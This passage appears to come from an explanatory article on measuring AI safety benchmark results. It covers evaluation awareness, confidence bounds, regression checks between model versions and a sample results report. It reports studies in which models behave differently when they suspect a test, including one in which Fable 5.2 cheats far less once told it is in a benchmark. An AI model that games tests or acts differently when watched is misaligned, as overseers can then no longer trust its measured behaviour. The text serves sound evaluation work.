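Language models often write that they appear to be in an evaluation, guess what it is testing, and occasionally change their behaviour in response (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its pass rate differs between tests and real use, even on the same requests.

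A model can do better or worse in an evaluation than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

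An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rates, but telling them what the evaluation tested did. The rates moved in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

A small experiment suggests the opposite danger for another model, Claude Fable 5.2, which could look far more honest on a test it recognises than it would be elsewhere. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice placed Anthropic models in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative,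 and these figures come from a single environment.

The review of 210 benchmarks suggests treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in deployment, then adding a safety margin. But Hsu and Arnesen's models failed more often in evaluations than in deployment, so the benchmark rate isn't always a lower limit. A developer has to measure the gap between the two rates to know which is higher.

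Likelihood-ratio weights can't supply the missing measurement, because they assume that the model's results on a given item stay the same between testing and use. Suppose users send exactly the benchmark's requests in the same proportions, and the model passes 97% of them in tests but 90% in use. Every ratio is 1, so the weighted estimate is still 97%.

If a model can distinguish tests from real use only through clues in its input, such as unrealistic file names, the analyst can treat those clues as part of the item and the problem as a change in the mix of items. Weighting can't correct for that change if every item looks like a test, because it can only give more influence to items the benchmark already contains, and none of them represents real use.

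Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly. A developer who could show that the pass rate in use is at most five points below the rate in tests could subtract five points from the lower bound. That figure would have to come from observations of real use, which have their own independent units and uncertainty. Such observations may also become harder to make. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment testing indicates that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

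### Comparing models and catching regressions

A bound that covers only the benchmark's own population can still be useful. Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model is worse than the last one, and they can check this by running both on the same templates with the same grader.

Suppose a new version of the model passes 930 of the 1,000 items in the invented benchmark. It fails the same 30 items as before, plus five variants in each of eight other templates. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the drop of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is weak evidence of a decline. Taking the difference within each template reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points and gives a 95% interval for the decline of roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points.

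This interval relies on a normal approximation, but the developer can check it with a simpler argument. All eight templates that changed got worse. If each had been equally likely to improve or decline, the probability of all eight declining would be 1/256. The developer has good reason to investigate before release, even without knowing the pass rate in real use.

The comparison is fair only if the test affects both versions in the same way. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1, by 23 percentage points without the added line and by 46 points with it. A developer who tested only with the line would have measured twice the improvement. A grader that favours one version's style would cause a similar error. Developers can check for both problems by changing the clues that reveal a test and by having people grade a sample of responses from each version.

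### A sample report

Readers can recompute the relative-entropy bound from the number of templates and the observed pass rate. A developer who chose this bound in advance could report the original result on the invented benchmark as follows.

> The model passed 970 of 1,000 items (97.0%). The items come from 50 templates with 20 variants each. We treat the template as the independent unit because variants of a template tend to pass or fail together. All 30 failures fell in three templates, with pass rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. Before the run, we chose a one-sided 95% confidence level and the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. With 95% confidence, the pass rate over new templates written in the same way and weighted equally is at least 87.2%. These data do not establish a pass rate of 95%. The bound applies to this version of the model with the published system prompt and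 automatic grader. We have not measured the grader's error rate, so the bound applies to the pass rate as graded. We wrote the templates after training ended, ran each item once, and chose this benchmark before seeing any results. The bound does not cover the mix of requests in real use, attackers who adapt their prompts, or changes in the model's behaviour when a prompt looks like a test. We publish the number of passes for every template with this report.
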